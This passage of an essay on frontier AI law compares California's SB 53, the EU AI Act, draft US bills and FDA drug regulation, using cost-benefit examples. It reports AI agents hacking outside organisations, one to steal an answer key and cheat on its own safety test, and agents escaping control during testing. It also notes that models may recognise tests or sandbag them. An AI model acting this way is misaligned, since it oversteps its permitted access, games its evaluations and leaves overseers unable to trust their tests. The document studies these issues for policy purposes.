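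Developers have reasons to promise more, since business customers may want evidence that a developer is careful, and a vague plan looks bad beside a rival's detailed one. But these pressures are weakest for dangers to third parties.

A standard set by someone other than the developer would help more than a larger fine. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes an earlier draft of the bill that would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but the auditors would only have checked whether a developer followed its own plan. Under Anthropic's proposal, an independent evaluator would review the company's risk report and publish any disagreement with its conclusions. The EU goes further because the law itself requires providers to reduce systemic risks. A provider can't escape that duty by leaving it out of a document, though the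 Commission still has to prove what adequate risk reduction would have been.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Hugging Face break-in was the first serious test of these laws. In an August letter to OpenAI on behalf of several states, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) described a days-long intrusion in which OpenAI's agent, which nobody had asked to attack another company, tried to steal an answer key to cheat on its own safety evaluation.

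SB 53 didn't cover the hack, as Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. Under the final text, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, which a break-in at a software company rarely does. The earlier draft also counted financial or property damage. OpenAI might still have broken SB 53 if it failed to follow its own safety plan during the tests, but that again depends on what the plan promised.

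California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation anyway, and his office subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in November. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) says the case concerns both public nuisance and deceptive safety claims. Both legal ideas are much older than SB 53 and don't depend on the promises in a safety plan.

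European officials have moved more slowly. In October the EU's AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had each hacked outside organisations (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could begin that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only asked the companies for information and was assessing their replies.

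The main legal obstacle is an exemption for research. Both companies' agents escaped during testing, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers testing, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Act doesn't cover testing, the EU's large fines won't apply to a stage of development in which agents have already attacked outsiders.

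The Commission has therefore fined neither company under the AI Act, and California does not appear to have collected a penalty under SB 53. A few months is too short to judge the European system. California's experience is less encouraging, because the best-known AI safety incident of the law's first year fell outside its reporting duty. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance elsewhere. New York has copied California's narrow definition of an incident.

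### Do inspections and fines change what companies do?

There is much more evidence from pollution law. Gray and Shimshack (2011), in *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement*, reviewed studies of how factories responded to inspections and penalties. Both reduced violations at the factory concerned and at other factories, whose managers seem to have concluded that the regulator was serious. Some factories that already obeyed the law cut their pollution further.

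One of the strongest results comes from Shimshack and Ward's study of American pulp and paper mills, which found that violations across a state fell by about two-thirds in the year after a regulator fined one mill there. Warnings without a fine had no detectable effect. Regulators often visit plants they already suspect, which can make inspections look useless or harmful, and such studies must account for this. The overall pattern is still fairly convincing.

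Frontier developers are so few that all of them would hear about a large fine within hours, so its effect on other companies could be at least as strong as it is among mills. But regulators can measure the waste a mill puts into a river and compare it with the limit in its permit, whereas SB 53 gives officials a document to read. If fines improve whatever officials can measure, they may lead to better safety reports without making models safer.

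### Lost sales and reputation

Some people think the size of a fine hardly matters because the bad publicity costs a company much more. Simple arithmetic can support this view. If a breach drove away customers who supplied 5% of a developer's $10 billion annual revenue, the company would lose $500 million a year in sales. The largest possible fine would be $300 million in the EU and $1 million per violation under SB 53.

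Whether customers leave seems to depend on who was harmed. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found that polluters' share prices fell by about as much as their legal penalties, with little sign of further reputational loss. The people harmed by the pollution were mostly not the company's customers. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) found that when companies deceived their own investors with false accounts, the reputational losses were more than seven times the legal penalties.

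If an AI agent broke into other companies' systems, customers might worry about their own networks. A model that would help a stranger make a pathogen is more like the polluting factory, because the harm would fall mainly on people who aren't customers. Concern for reputation is therefore least reliable as a deterrent for some of the worst dangers. It can do more to discourage lying, especially once a developer has sold shares to the public. This is one reason to make companies publish specific claims that somebody can later prove false.

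A regulator can also block sales. In urgent cases, the Commission can order a company to keep a model off the EU market before opening formal proceedings. Suppose the $10 billion developer earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU. If an order stopped all of those sales, the company would lose as much revenue in eight weeks as it would pay under the largest possible fine.

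## When a government may stop a model as an imminent threat

A sales ban can prevent a disaster instead of making the developer pay for it afterwards, but it can also take a harmless product away from millions of people. Lawmakers have mostly tried to limit the power to "imminent" threats, but that word offers little help with the decisions an official would have to make.

### When stopping is worth it

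Let p be the chance that a model causes a disaster, H the size of the harm, and D the cost of delay, including the benefits that customers and outsiders would miss. If a delay would remove the danger, the government should stop the model when

pH > D.

In the running example, a model without the $20 million safeguard has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $10 billion harm, so the expected harm, pH, is $100 million a year. A delay that removed this danger at a cost of $50 million would be well worth it, although few people would call a 1% chance imminent.

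The rule assumes someone uses the delay to fix the problem. A three-month pause that left the model unchanged would cost $50 million and avoid only $25 million in harm, a quarter of the year's expected total. If the developer installed the safeguard during the pause, society would also gain $30 million a year afterwards, and the pause would pay for itself about ten months after release.

The chance of harm that justifies a stop is D/H, the cost of stopping divided by the size of the harm. For a delay that costs $50 million, it is 5% if the harm is $1 billion, 0.5% if the harm is $10 billion and 0.005% if the harm is $1 trillion. Withdrawing a popular model might cost $1 billion, which would raise the threshold for a $10 billion harm to 10%, while switching off one risky feature for $5 million would lower it to 0.05%. No single probability written into a law could suit all these cases.

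### What "imminent" leaves open

A legal threshold can set how severe the harm must be, how likely, how soon it must be expected, and how well officials must prove all this. Frontier AI laws are fairly exact about severity and usually adopt SB 53's figures. "Imminent" seems to refer to timing, though many people would also take it to mean that the harm is likely.

Waiting can be better than stopping a model immediately if further testing would show whether it is dangerous. Suppose officials think a model is equally likely to be safe or to carry a 2% yearly chance of the $10 billion harm, which averages out to the same 1%, and another month of testing would show which. Stopping the model now costs $50 million. Waiting a month exposes the public to about $8 million of expected harm, and there is a 50% chance that officials then stop the model anyway, which adds $25 million on average. Waiting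 is therefore the better choice, with an expected cost of about $33 million.

But if the developer plans to publish the model's weights during that month, officials who wait will be unable to stop people from running copies. Expected harm to the public would average $100 million a year for as long as people ran them, so officials should act now. They should judge imminence by their last useful chance to intervene, which may come years before anyone is hurt.

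A statute that says only "imminent" leaves judges to work out what the government must prove. In an ordinary civil case, a claimant must show that a fact is more likely true than not. If the government must prove that a catastrophe will happen, it has to show a chance above 50%, a hundred times the 0.5% that justifies a $50 million delay in the running example. If it must prove only that the model carries at least a 0.5% risk, it could win while thinking that a catastrophe probably won't happen.

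### From SB 1047 to Anthropic's draft bill

Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general seek penalties for breaches of its safety duties even if no one had been harmed. Anthropic asked for less enforcement before harm occurred. Amendments that August limited the main fines to breaches that caused harm or posed an "imminent risk or threat to public safety", a phrase the bill didn't define. The attorney general could still have asked a court for an injunction.

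In the running example, a developer might have broken the law by leaving out the safeguard. If a court took "imminent" to mean likely and soon, a 1% yearly risk wouldn't qualify, and the state couldn't collect a fine until after a disaster. The penalty for conduct would then become another penalty for harm, which does little to deter a developer with $2 billion to lose.

Anthropic's June 2026 framework used the word "imminent" more sparingly. It offered lawmakers several ways to block or deter unsafe models. In one, an agency could act if a developer hadn't completed the required evaluations, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked enough time or access, or if an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, bar it from deploying more models until it had fixed the problem and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in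 use. Imminence affected only how quickly the agency could act. If the agency normally had to go to court, it might impose a temporary remedy when the threat was imminent, but the remedy would lapse unless a court upheld it.

In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft would allow a model to be blocked only if the risk was "foreseeable and imminent" and met SB 53's thresholds for harm. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

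Under the procedure, independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine developers and their models. An evaluator that found such a risk would have 72 hours after completing its assessment to report it, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., before it could suspend the model. No other federal agency could suspend it.

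Critics thought this would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it already was. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft would require the judge to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public, but not how leaving the model available might harm them.

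Calvin's last objection may be slightly overstated, because a judge who had just found an imminent risk of mass death would be unlikely to ignore it. But the wording could matter in a close case. The objection about state courts is stronger, since the draft would replace an existing route with one that has a demanding test.

The draft's high bar also fits badly with its slow procedure. If preparing and hearing a case took 30 days, a 1% yearly risk of the $10 billion harm would expose the public to about $8 million of expected harm over that period. A 10% chance of the same harm within those 30 days would expose the public to $1 billion. The draft would send only the second kind of case to court, even though delay is much more dangerous in such cases.

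Anthropic defended the draft as a bill that would require testing, publication of the results and outside review. Ghaffary (2026) reported in *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* that a spokesperson said it "grants the federal government the ability to block or deter dangerous deployments". The spokesperson also said the bill represented the June framework. That is fair for court enforcement, which the framework had listed as an option, but the framework had not made imminence a general condition. After several days of criticism, the company's head of federal affairs called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

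### Blocking powers in the three congressional bills

The first version of the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists two more sponsors from each party and shows the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

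The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines the phrase as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so its test may differ from the similar-sounding one in Anthropic's draft. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of harm above the usual thresholds. On a literal reading, the risk must exist now, but the harm need not be close or probable. The 1% yearly chance in the running example could qualify if a court thought it "material". A developer would argue that Congress must have meant "imminent" to add something, and a judge might agree.

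The same bill contains a definition much closer to the stopping rule. Outside evaluators would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. But this test applies only to the evaluators' assessments, not to emergency orders. An evaluator could conclude that a model does more harm than good on average while the Secretary's lawyers were still debating whether the danger was imminent.

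Emergency orders would take effect quickly and expire unless the Secretary justified them again. After a preliminary determination, the Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, without advance notice if the danger left no time for it. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, which the Secretary would have to hold and decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary would have to show "adequate evidence" for the order, but would also judge that evidence, perhaps through a hearing officer. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding.

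Ordinary court review would begin only after a final order, and a judge could overturn the order only on limited grounds, such as that it was arbitrary or unlawful. Anthropic's draft instead has a judge decide before there is a final order, without deferring to officials.

The civil penalty for disobeying an order is up to $10 million a day. A developer that earned $10 billion a year from the suspended model would take in about $27 million a day by ignoring the order, so the penalty alone might not deter it. But the Attorney General could also get a court order without proving irreparable harm, and people who wilfully broke an emergency order could face up to ten years in prison.

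Trahan has since revised the bill, but Obernolte hasn't formally joined the new version. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revision wouldn't override stronger state laws, unlike the July version. Targeted News Service reported that Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, so the government wouldn't need to show an emergency to keep a new model off the market.

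The SAFE AI Act would let the government stop a model on two grounds. Models would have to meet government safety standards before release, and the Secretary of Commerce could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. A separate, narrower emergency power would cover a "serious and immediate danger", as Representative Sara Jacobs put it in her office's announcement. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take 18 months. Until then, the government would have to rely mainly on the emergency power.

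| Proposal | What could justify a stop | Who decides first |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Missing or inadequate evaluation, or significant catastrophic risk despite safeguards | An agency or a court, depending on the option |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk | A federal judge |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Present or impending catastrophic risk | The Secretary of Commerce |
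| MONITOR Act | Lack of approval | A regulator in the Commerce Department |
| SAFE AI Act | Failure to meet safety standards, or serious and immediate danger in an emergency | The Secretary of Commerce |

Another bill may follow. In September, Senate negotiators wanted to let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court, but Stan reported that they hadn't agreed how strong the blocking power should be.

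### How courts have read "endangerment"

American judges interpreting similar words in pollution cases haven't usually required proof that a disaster is likely. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), makers of lead additives for petrol challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's limits. The law applied to additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health, and the companies argued that the agency had to prove actual harm. A federal appeals court disagreed by five votes to four. It held that danger depends on both probability and severity, so a smaller chance can be enough when the harm would be greater. The following year Congress wrote a more openly precautionary standard into the Clean Air Act.

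The court's reasoning is close to the rule that compares pH with D. But the agency had evidence that millions of people were already absorbing lead, and it planned to reduce lead over several years. A regulator that wanted to halt an AI model overnight because of a harm that had never happened would be asking a court for much more.

The evidence was weaker in *Reserve Mining Co. v. EPA* (1975). An iron ore company was dumping waste containing asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior, which supplied drinking water to nearby towns. A trial judge ordered the plant to stop at once. The appeals court accepted that the discharge endangered health, though nobody had shown that harm was more likely than not. But it thought the danger wasn't imminent, so it gave the company a reasonable time to move its waste disposal onto land.

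In that case, the government could act even if the threat was not imminent, and imminence determined how quickly the company had to stop. Anthropic's June framework used the word in much the same way. The approach suits AI when developers can fix a problem while the model stays in use. It works badly when the model's weights are about to become public, because a reasonable time to comply would be long enough for the danger to become permanent.

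In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a case about contaminated land, the Supreme Court said that an imminent threat must exist now, although its effects may come later. The ruling would help a government relying on the FRONTIER Act's "present or impending" wording. But judges read each statute in context and may hesitate to treat a model's possible misuse like waste already in the ground.

Courts also have to act on incomplete evidence when someone asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts until trial. In 1986 Judge Richard Posner expressed the choice as a formula. If P is the chance that the claimant deserves to win, the court should grant the order when

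P × (harm from wrongly refusing it) > (1 − P) × (harm from wrongly granting it).

Suppose the model is either safe or has a 2% yearly chance of causing the $10 billion harm. Wrongly leaving the dangerous version in use for a year would cost $200 million on average, while wrongly stopping the safe one would cost $50 million. The court should therefore stop the model if it thinks the model is more than 20% likely to be the dangerous version.

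The Supreme Court's usual test is less favourable to the government. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Court required claimants to show that irreparable harm is likely, and rejected a lower court's view that a possibility was enough. Even if everyone agreed that the model had a 2% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, the harm wouldn't be likely in the ordinary sense. A bill that requires officials to go to court should therefore specify how judges should treat a small chance of an enormous loss.

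### Why the evidence may arrive too late

A model's danger depends partly on what its users will do. A model that gives useful advice on viruses may be harmless when only hospital researchers use it but dangerous once an extremist has access. Before release, officials have to predict who will use the model and whether its safeguards will prevent misuse. A partial order, which limits a model's use without stopping it entirely, reduces this problem. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could restrict particular users, purposes or means of access, or allow use only while a specified safeguard was in place. Since a narrower order is less disruptive, weaker evidence can justify it.

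The FRONTIER Act's orders would also cover modified copies and new models trained substantially on the original's outputs. They would bind the developer, its affiliates, and anyone who knew of the order and worked with them. But they would do little about a stranger abroad who had already downloaded the model. The government has its best chance to act just before publication, when nobody has yet seen how the public will use the model.

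Tests can also make a dangerous model look safe, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Suppose five of the models that officials test are dangerous, and the test would normally catch four of them. If two of those four recognised the test and behaved well, officials would catch only two and clear the other three. They might never learn that the test had become less reliable. A model might also deliberately perform badly on tests of what it can do.

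A government can't show that a model has crossed a danger threshold without a way to measure the danger, and some dangers don't yet have a good test. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) analyses a proposal that OpenAI published in June and points out that no agreed method exists for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. The proposal also leaves "severe risk" undefined.

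Requiring strong evidence of imminent danger before officials can stop a model gives developers a reason to test less. A developer that tests thoroughly may produce the evidence for stopping its own model, while one that runs a few easy tests can keep selling. Anthropic's June framework reduces this incentive by treating a missing or inadequate evaluation as a reason to block deployment. The July FRONTIER Act would give outside evaluators access to a very large developer's unredacted records at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

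Reports of smaller incidents could also give officials evidence earlier. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post about the July bill, notes that three of the bill's four kinds of critical safety incident require no actual harm. But the post objects that the government would see a lot and could act only on large events. For example, officials might learn that a model had escaped its developer's control and still have to show that the next escape could kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

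### The case for a high bar

A government that can stop AI models can use that power to reward friendly companies and punish others. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Members of Congress from both parties asked what legal authority the department had used, how it had evaluated the models and what criteria it had applied, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026).

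OpenAI then limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and had to wait until July for approval to launch it widely. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the limit was voluntary only in a narrow sense, because OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz similarly attributed Anthropic's draft to the company's fear that rules would be enforced against it alone.

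These events support requiring clear criteria and quick access to an independent judge. They don't show that Congress should withhold the power, because the government restricted the models without any of the three bills. A statute could even limit what officials do now. For example, the July FRONTIER Act would make its procedure the only lawful way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An official could still try to cite a different reason, such as foreign espionage.

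False alarms are the other main concern. Suppose the test in the earlier example catches four of the five dangerous models but also flags 19 of the 95 safe ones. Delaying all 23 at $50 million each would cost $1.15 billion. If each dangerous model would otherwise have a 10% chance of causing the $10 billion harm, the delays would prevent $4 billion of expected harm. The policy would be worthwhile even though officials would be wrong about 19 of the 23 models they stop. If the chance were only 2%, the delays would prevent $800 million of expected harm, which is less than they would cost.

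The public might not tolerate 19 mistakes in 23, whatever the arithmetic. Each mistake would give developers a reason to fight the next order and make officials more reluctant to issue one. It could also interrupt services that hospitals or schools depend on. The standard for stopping a model should therefore be higher if it is already in wide use than if it is awaiting release. If a developer earned all of its $10 billion in yearly revenue from one model, a 45-day suspension would cost it about $1.2 billion in sales. Society would lose less than that if customers could switch to a rival, but more if they had built important systems that only worked with the suspended model.

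### Alternatives to proving an imminent threat

A law could use a capability trigger instead of requiring officials to predict a catastrophe. For example, it could forbid a developer to sell a model that gives expert help with pathogens unless a team monitors its use around the clock. Officials would have to establish what the model can do and whether the team exists, but they would not have to estimate the yearly chance of an attack. Regulators have closed reactors and grounded aircraft on roughly this basis, without proving that an accident was close.

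Such a trigger gives the developer a clear way to avoid being stopped. Suppose a developer without a monitoring team faced a 45-day suspension. Even if only a fifth of the $1.2 billion in lost sales was profit, the suspension would cost the developer about $250 million. The developer would therefore buy the $20 million safeguard if it expected at least an 8% chance of such an order each year. A power limited to imminent threats would probably add nothing to this incentive, because a missing team in an otherwise normal year doesn't look like an emergency.

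Capability triggers can be too broad or go out of date. A model might score high on a test of dangerous knowledge but be unable to help with the practical work of making a weapon, or a safeguard might stop working when attackers learn to evade it. The SAFE AI Act would therefore let a government body require developers to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. The growth limits might prevent a sudden jump past the safeguards, but their effectiveness depends on how accurately capabilities are measured.

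Officials can act on weaker evidence when an order is temporary, because a mistake lasts only a few weeks. The FRONTIER Act requires more of the Secretary the longer an order lasts, which is a sensible way to combine speed with proof. Its weak point is that the Secretary both issues the provisional order and decides the developer's first appeal. If the Secretary could act immediately but the order lapsed unless a judge upheld it within, say, two weeks, the process would keep most of its speed and political misuse would be harder. Anthropic's June framework included a version of this.

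If a model needs six months of testing, a 45-day order will expire while officials know little more than when they issued it. Repeated renewals could also turn a temporary order into a permanent ban. The FRONTIER Act addresses part of this by requiring each order to state the conditions for lifting it, so that the developer knows what to work towards.

The most demanding alternative is to make the developer prove that its model is safe enough, as drug companies must before sale. This puts the burden of uncertainty on the company, which is best placed to reduce it, and removes the reward for not investigating the risks. But it could keep useful models off the market when nobody knows how to prove safety. Officials would also have a reason to be too cautious, because hardly anyone would blame them for benefits that never appeared. For example, they might block a model with a 0.1% chance of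 causing the $10 billion harm, which would prevent $10 million of expected harm at a cost of $50 million.

Khan notes that OpenAI's proposal would require a government evaluation before release, but the evaluator couldn't block the model, and the developer could release it if the evaluator missed a deadline. Under a licensing rule, the developer would have to wait for approval. An agency with too few staff would therefore stop almost no models under OpenAI's rule and almost all of them under a licensing rule, whatever the law said about imminence.

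## Medicines: proof of safety before sale

American drug companies already work under a licensing rule like the one the MONITOR Act would create for AI. The *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (U.S. Congress, 1938) forbids anyone to sell a new drug across state lines without approval. The company bears the burden of proof. Even if it has spent ten years on a drug, it earns nothing from it until it has convinced the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and works.

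Delay is a strong incentive because the company can't avoid it. Suppose a frontier developer's new model would earn $600 million in profit a year, or about $1.6 million a day. If a regulator refused to approve the model without the $20 million safeguard from the running example, the developer would lose more by waiting two weeks than by buying the safeguard. The developer would buy it even if it had only $2 billion to lose, or thought a catastrophe was impossible. But delay, like a large fine, pushes companies to meet bad demands as well as good ones, so the value of the system depends on what companies have to prove.

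### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company first tests a compound in the laboratory and on animals. Before giving it to people, it must send the FDA the results and a plan for the first human trial, then wait 30 days. FDA's *Drug Approval*, a fictional case study written for teaching, explains that the agency can block the trial with a "clinical hold" or allow it with restrictions. If the FDA doesn't respond in that time, the company can start the trial, but it can't sell the drug without the agency's explicit approval.

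| Stage | Main purpose | Typical size or length |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | Find out whether human trials would be reasonably safe | 3–6 years |
| Phase 1 trial | Look for side effects and a suitable dose | 20–80 people |
| Phase 2 trial | See whether the drug seems to work | A few dozen to 300 people |
| Phase 3 trial | Confirm benefits and risks in a larger group | Several hundred to 3,000 people |
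| FDA review | Check the evidence, the label and the factory | 6–12 months |
| Monitoring after sale | Find harms that the trials missed | As long as the drug is on sale |

The three trial phases together usually take six or seven years. Companies pay fees that help fund the reviewers, and in return the agency aims to decide on 90% of standard applications within ten months.

No drug is completely safe, so the FDA calls a drug "safe" when its benefits appear to outweigh its known risks. Most of the evidence comes from the company seeking approval, which has a reason to make the results look good, so FDA inspectors compare the data with patients' records at 300 to 400 trial sites a year. They put about 3% of those inspections in the most serious category, which includes falsified data.

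Rare harms can go undetected even in honestly run trials, so monitoring continues after approval. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, there is about a 74% chance that a trial giving it to 3,000 people will have no deaths from it.

### The disasters behind the 1938 and 1962 laws

In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous relative of antifreeze, and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The company had not tested the mixture for safety, and no law required it to. Congress responded with the 1938 Act, which made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

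The 1938 Act covered only a drug's safety, not whether it worked. For that reason, the FDA let the application for a drug called Lutrexin take effect even though it had told the maker that its studies didn't justify its claims of effectiveness, as the U.S. Supreme Court later described.

That changed after thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. The FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had repeatedly asked for more safety data, and the company never won approval to sell the drug as a sedative in the United States. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove a drug's effectiveness through "adequate and well-controlled investigations" and to get the FDA's explicit approval before selling it.

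Thalidomide is often cited, largely rightly, as a success for approval before sale. But the manufacturer had already given the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors for loosely supervised trials, and some of their patients gave birth to babies harmed by it. The 1962 law therefore tightened the rules for trials too.

### Suspending a drug as an imminent hazard

After approval, much of the burden moves back to the government, which must give the company notice and a chance for a hearing before it can withdraw the approval. The process can be slow. FDA officials proposed withdrawing approval of Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in October 2020, after a trial failed to confirm that it helped. The drug kept its approval until April 2023.

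In an emergency, section 355(e) of the law lets the health secretary suspend an approval immediately and offer an expedited hearing afterwards. The secretary must find "an imminent hazard to the public health" and can't delegate the decision. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General Administrative Rulings and Decisions* (1977) says the FDA reads this phrase to mean a danger that needs immediate correction and is too serious to leave in place during a hearing. Officials may declare a hazard at any point in the chain of events that could lead to harm, without waiting for the final injury.

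The first drug to lose its approval this way was phenformin, which helped diabetics control their blood sugar. It could cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half of those who developed it. In October 1976, an FDA advisory committee unanimously recommended removing it from the market. A consumer group petitioned the secretary on 22 April 1977, and he issued the order on 25 July, giving companies until 23 October to end general sales.

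The secretary considered five things:

- how severe the harm could be while ordinary withdrawal proceedings ran their course;
- how likely that harm was;
- what sudden removal would do to current patients;
- whether the ordinary proceedings would probably end in withdrawal anyway;
- whether something less drastic would protect the public.

These criteria avoid most of the problems with the word "imminent" because they depend on what would happen if the government waited. FDA staff estimated that the ordinary process would take 6 to 12 months, during which 10 to 700 people could die.

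Several doctors and patients sued to keep the drug available. In *Memorandum and Order*, federal judge Corcoran refused to block the suspension. He rejected the argument that an imminent hazard had to be a crisis and held that a substantial likelihood of serious harm during the proceedings was enough, even though much of the data was old and experts disagreed about it. He also allowed the 90-day phase-out, which gave patients time to change treatment, and let the few who needed the drug keep getting it.

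So the government took three months after the petition to use its power to act "immediately", and the action took three more months to take full effect. At the FDA's estimate of 4 to 60 deaths a month, continued use would have killed 24 to 360 people over those six months. Some of the delay was sensible, but an AI regulator couldn't wait that long if a developer was about to publish a model's weights.

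Officials also had a kind of evidence about phenformin that they may never have about AI. The FDA's figures imply that about 370,000 people were taking the drug. Each had at most a 0.2% yearly chance of dying from lactic acidosis, but with so many users, some deaths were almost certain. An AI model with a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe has about a 99.5% chance of causing none during six months of proceedings. A judge could accept everything in the phenformin ruling and still find no "substantial likelihood" of harm from the model.

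Secretaries have rarely used the power since. In the 1980s the same consumer group asked for a ban on phenylbutazone, an anti-inflammatory drug. Pink Sheet's *Phenylbutazone/Oxyphenbutazone Labeling Revisions Requested by Heckler* reports that the secretary refused and asked for stronger labels instead.

Companies usually withdraw a dangerous drug voluntarily. A company that fights to keep selling after an FDA warning gives future claimants good evidence that it knew the risk, and doctors may stop prescribing the drug anyway. Withdrawal also spares the FDA a hearing. Voluntary withdrawal works because the government could eventually force the drug off the market and injured patients can sue. An AI developer that faced neither threat would have much less reason to cooperate.

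### Lawsuits over approved drugs

Approval generally doesn't protect a drug company from lawsuits. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), Diana Levine had lost part of her arm to gangrene after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug in a risky way. Wyeth, the drug's maker, argued that the FDA's approval of the warning label should block her claim under Vermont law. The Supreme Court disagreed, six to three. It reasoned that Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for permission, and that the manufacturer, not the FDA, was mainly responsible for keeping the label up to date. A company can still escape such a claim if it shows clearly that the FDA would have rejected the stronger warning.

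The ruling treats FDA approval as a minimum standard. That suits products whose makers keep learning about them after sale, as drug makers do and AI developers do even more. The argument against this is that juries see only the injured patient, while the FDA also considers everyone the drug helps. Congress has accepted a similar argument for certain medical devices, for which approval after the strictest review blocks most claims under state law.

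Lawsuits can cost a drug company money even after regulators have approved its drug, as happened with Vioxx. Merck began selling this painkiller in 1999 and withdrew it in September 2004, after a clinical trial found that long-term use raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion, about twice the drug's 2003 sales, to settle most of the resulting lawsuits without admitting fault.

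The settlement was still small compared with the possible harm. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The settlement comes to roughly $35,000 to $55,000 per case. Many victims couldn't prove that the drug, rather than age or smoking, had caused their heart attacks. Merck also lost about $27 billion in market value on the day it withdrew Vioxx, though that figure already includes the damages investors expected it to pay.

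### Responsible executives and no-fault compensation

Drug law can also punish executives who didn't know about a violation. FDA inspectors found rodents in a supermarket chain's warehouses, and the chain didn't fix the problem after a warning. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the chain's president, John Park. Under the Park doctrine, managers commit a misdemeanour if they had the authority to prevent or correct a violation of food and drug law and failed to do so. They can defend themselves by showing that they were powerless to prevent it.

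Park's fine was only $250, but the doctrine also applies to drug makers, and a first offence can bring up to a year in prison. In 2007 three executives of the company that sold OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, pleaded guilty to misdemeanours over its misleading marketing and agreed to pay a total of $34.5 million. A payment that large would far exceed the $200,000 a year that the chief executive in the running example gains by skipping the safeguard.

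Lawmakers could copy the doctrine for AI, but only for duties as easy to check as keeping rats out of a warehouse. A duty to store model weights securely or report incidents might qualify, but a vague duty to test adequately would not.

Congress took a different approach to vaccines. In the early 1980s, lawsuits over a whooping cough vaccine drove several makers out of the market and threatened the supply. A 1986 law created a no-fault scheme, funded by a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents. People who suffer a listed injury within a set time of vaccination don't have to prove that the vaccine caused it or that anyone was careless. They must apply to the scheme before suing the manufacturer, and the law bars claims that the vaccine could have been designed more safely.

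The scheme pays some people who would lose in court, and it keeps useful products on sale. But the tax, like the flat fees that nuclear operators paid the US government, doesn't reward care. The scheme relies on the FDA to keep vaccines safe.

### A fine that companies can safely ignore

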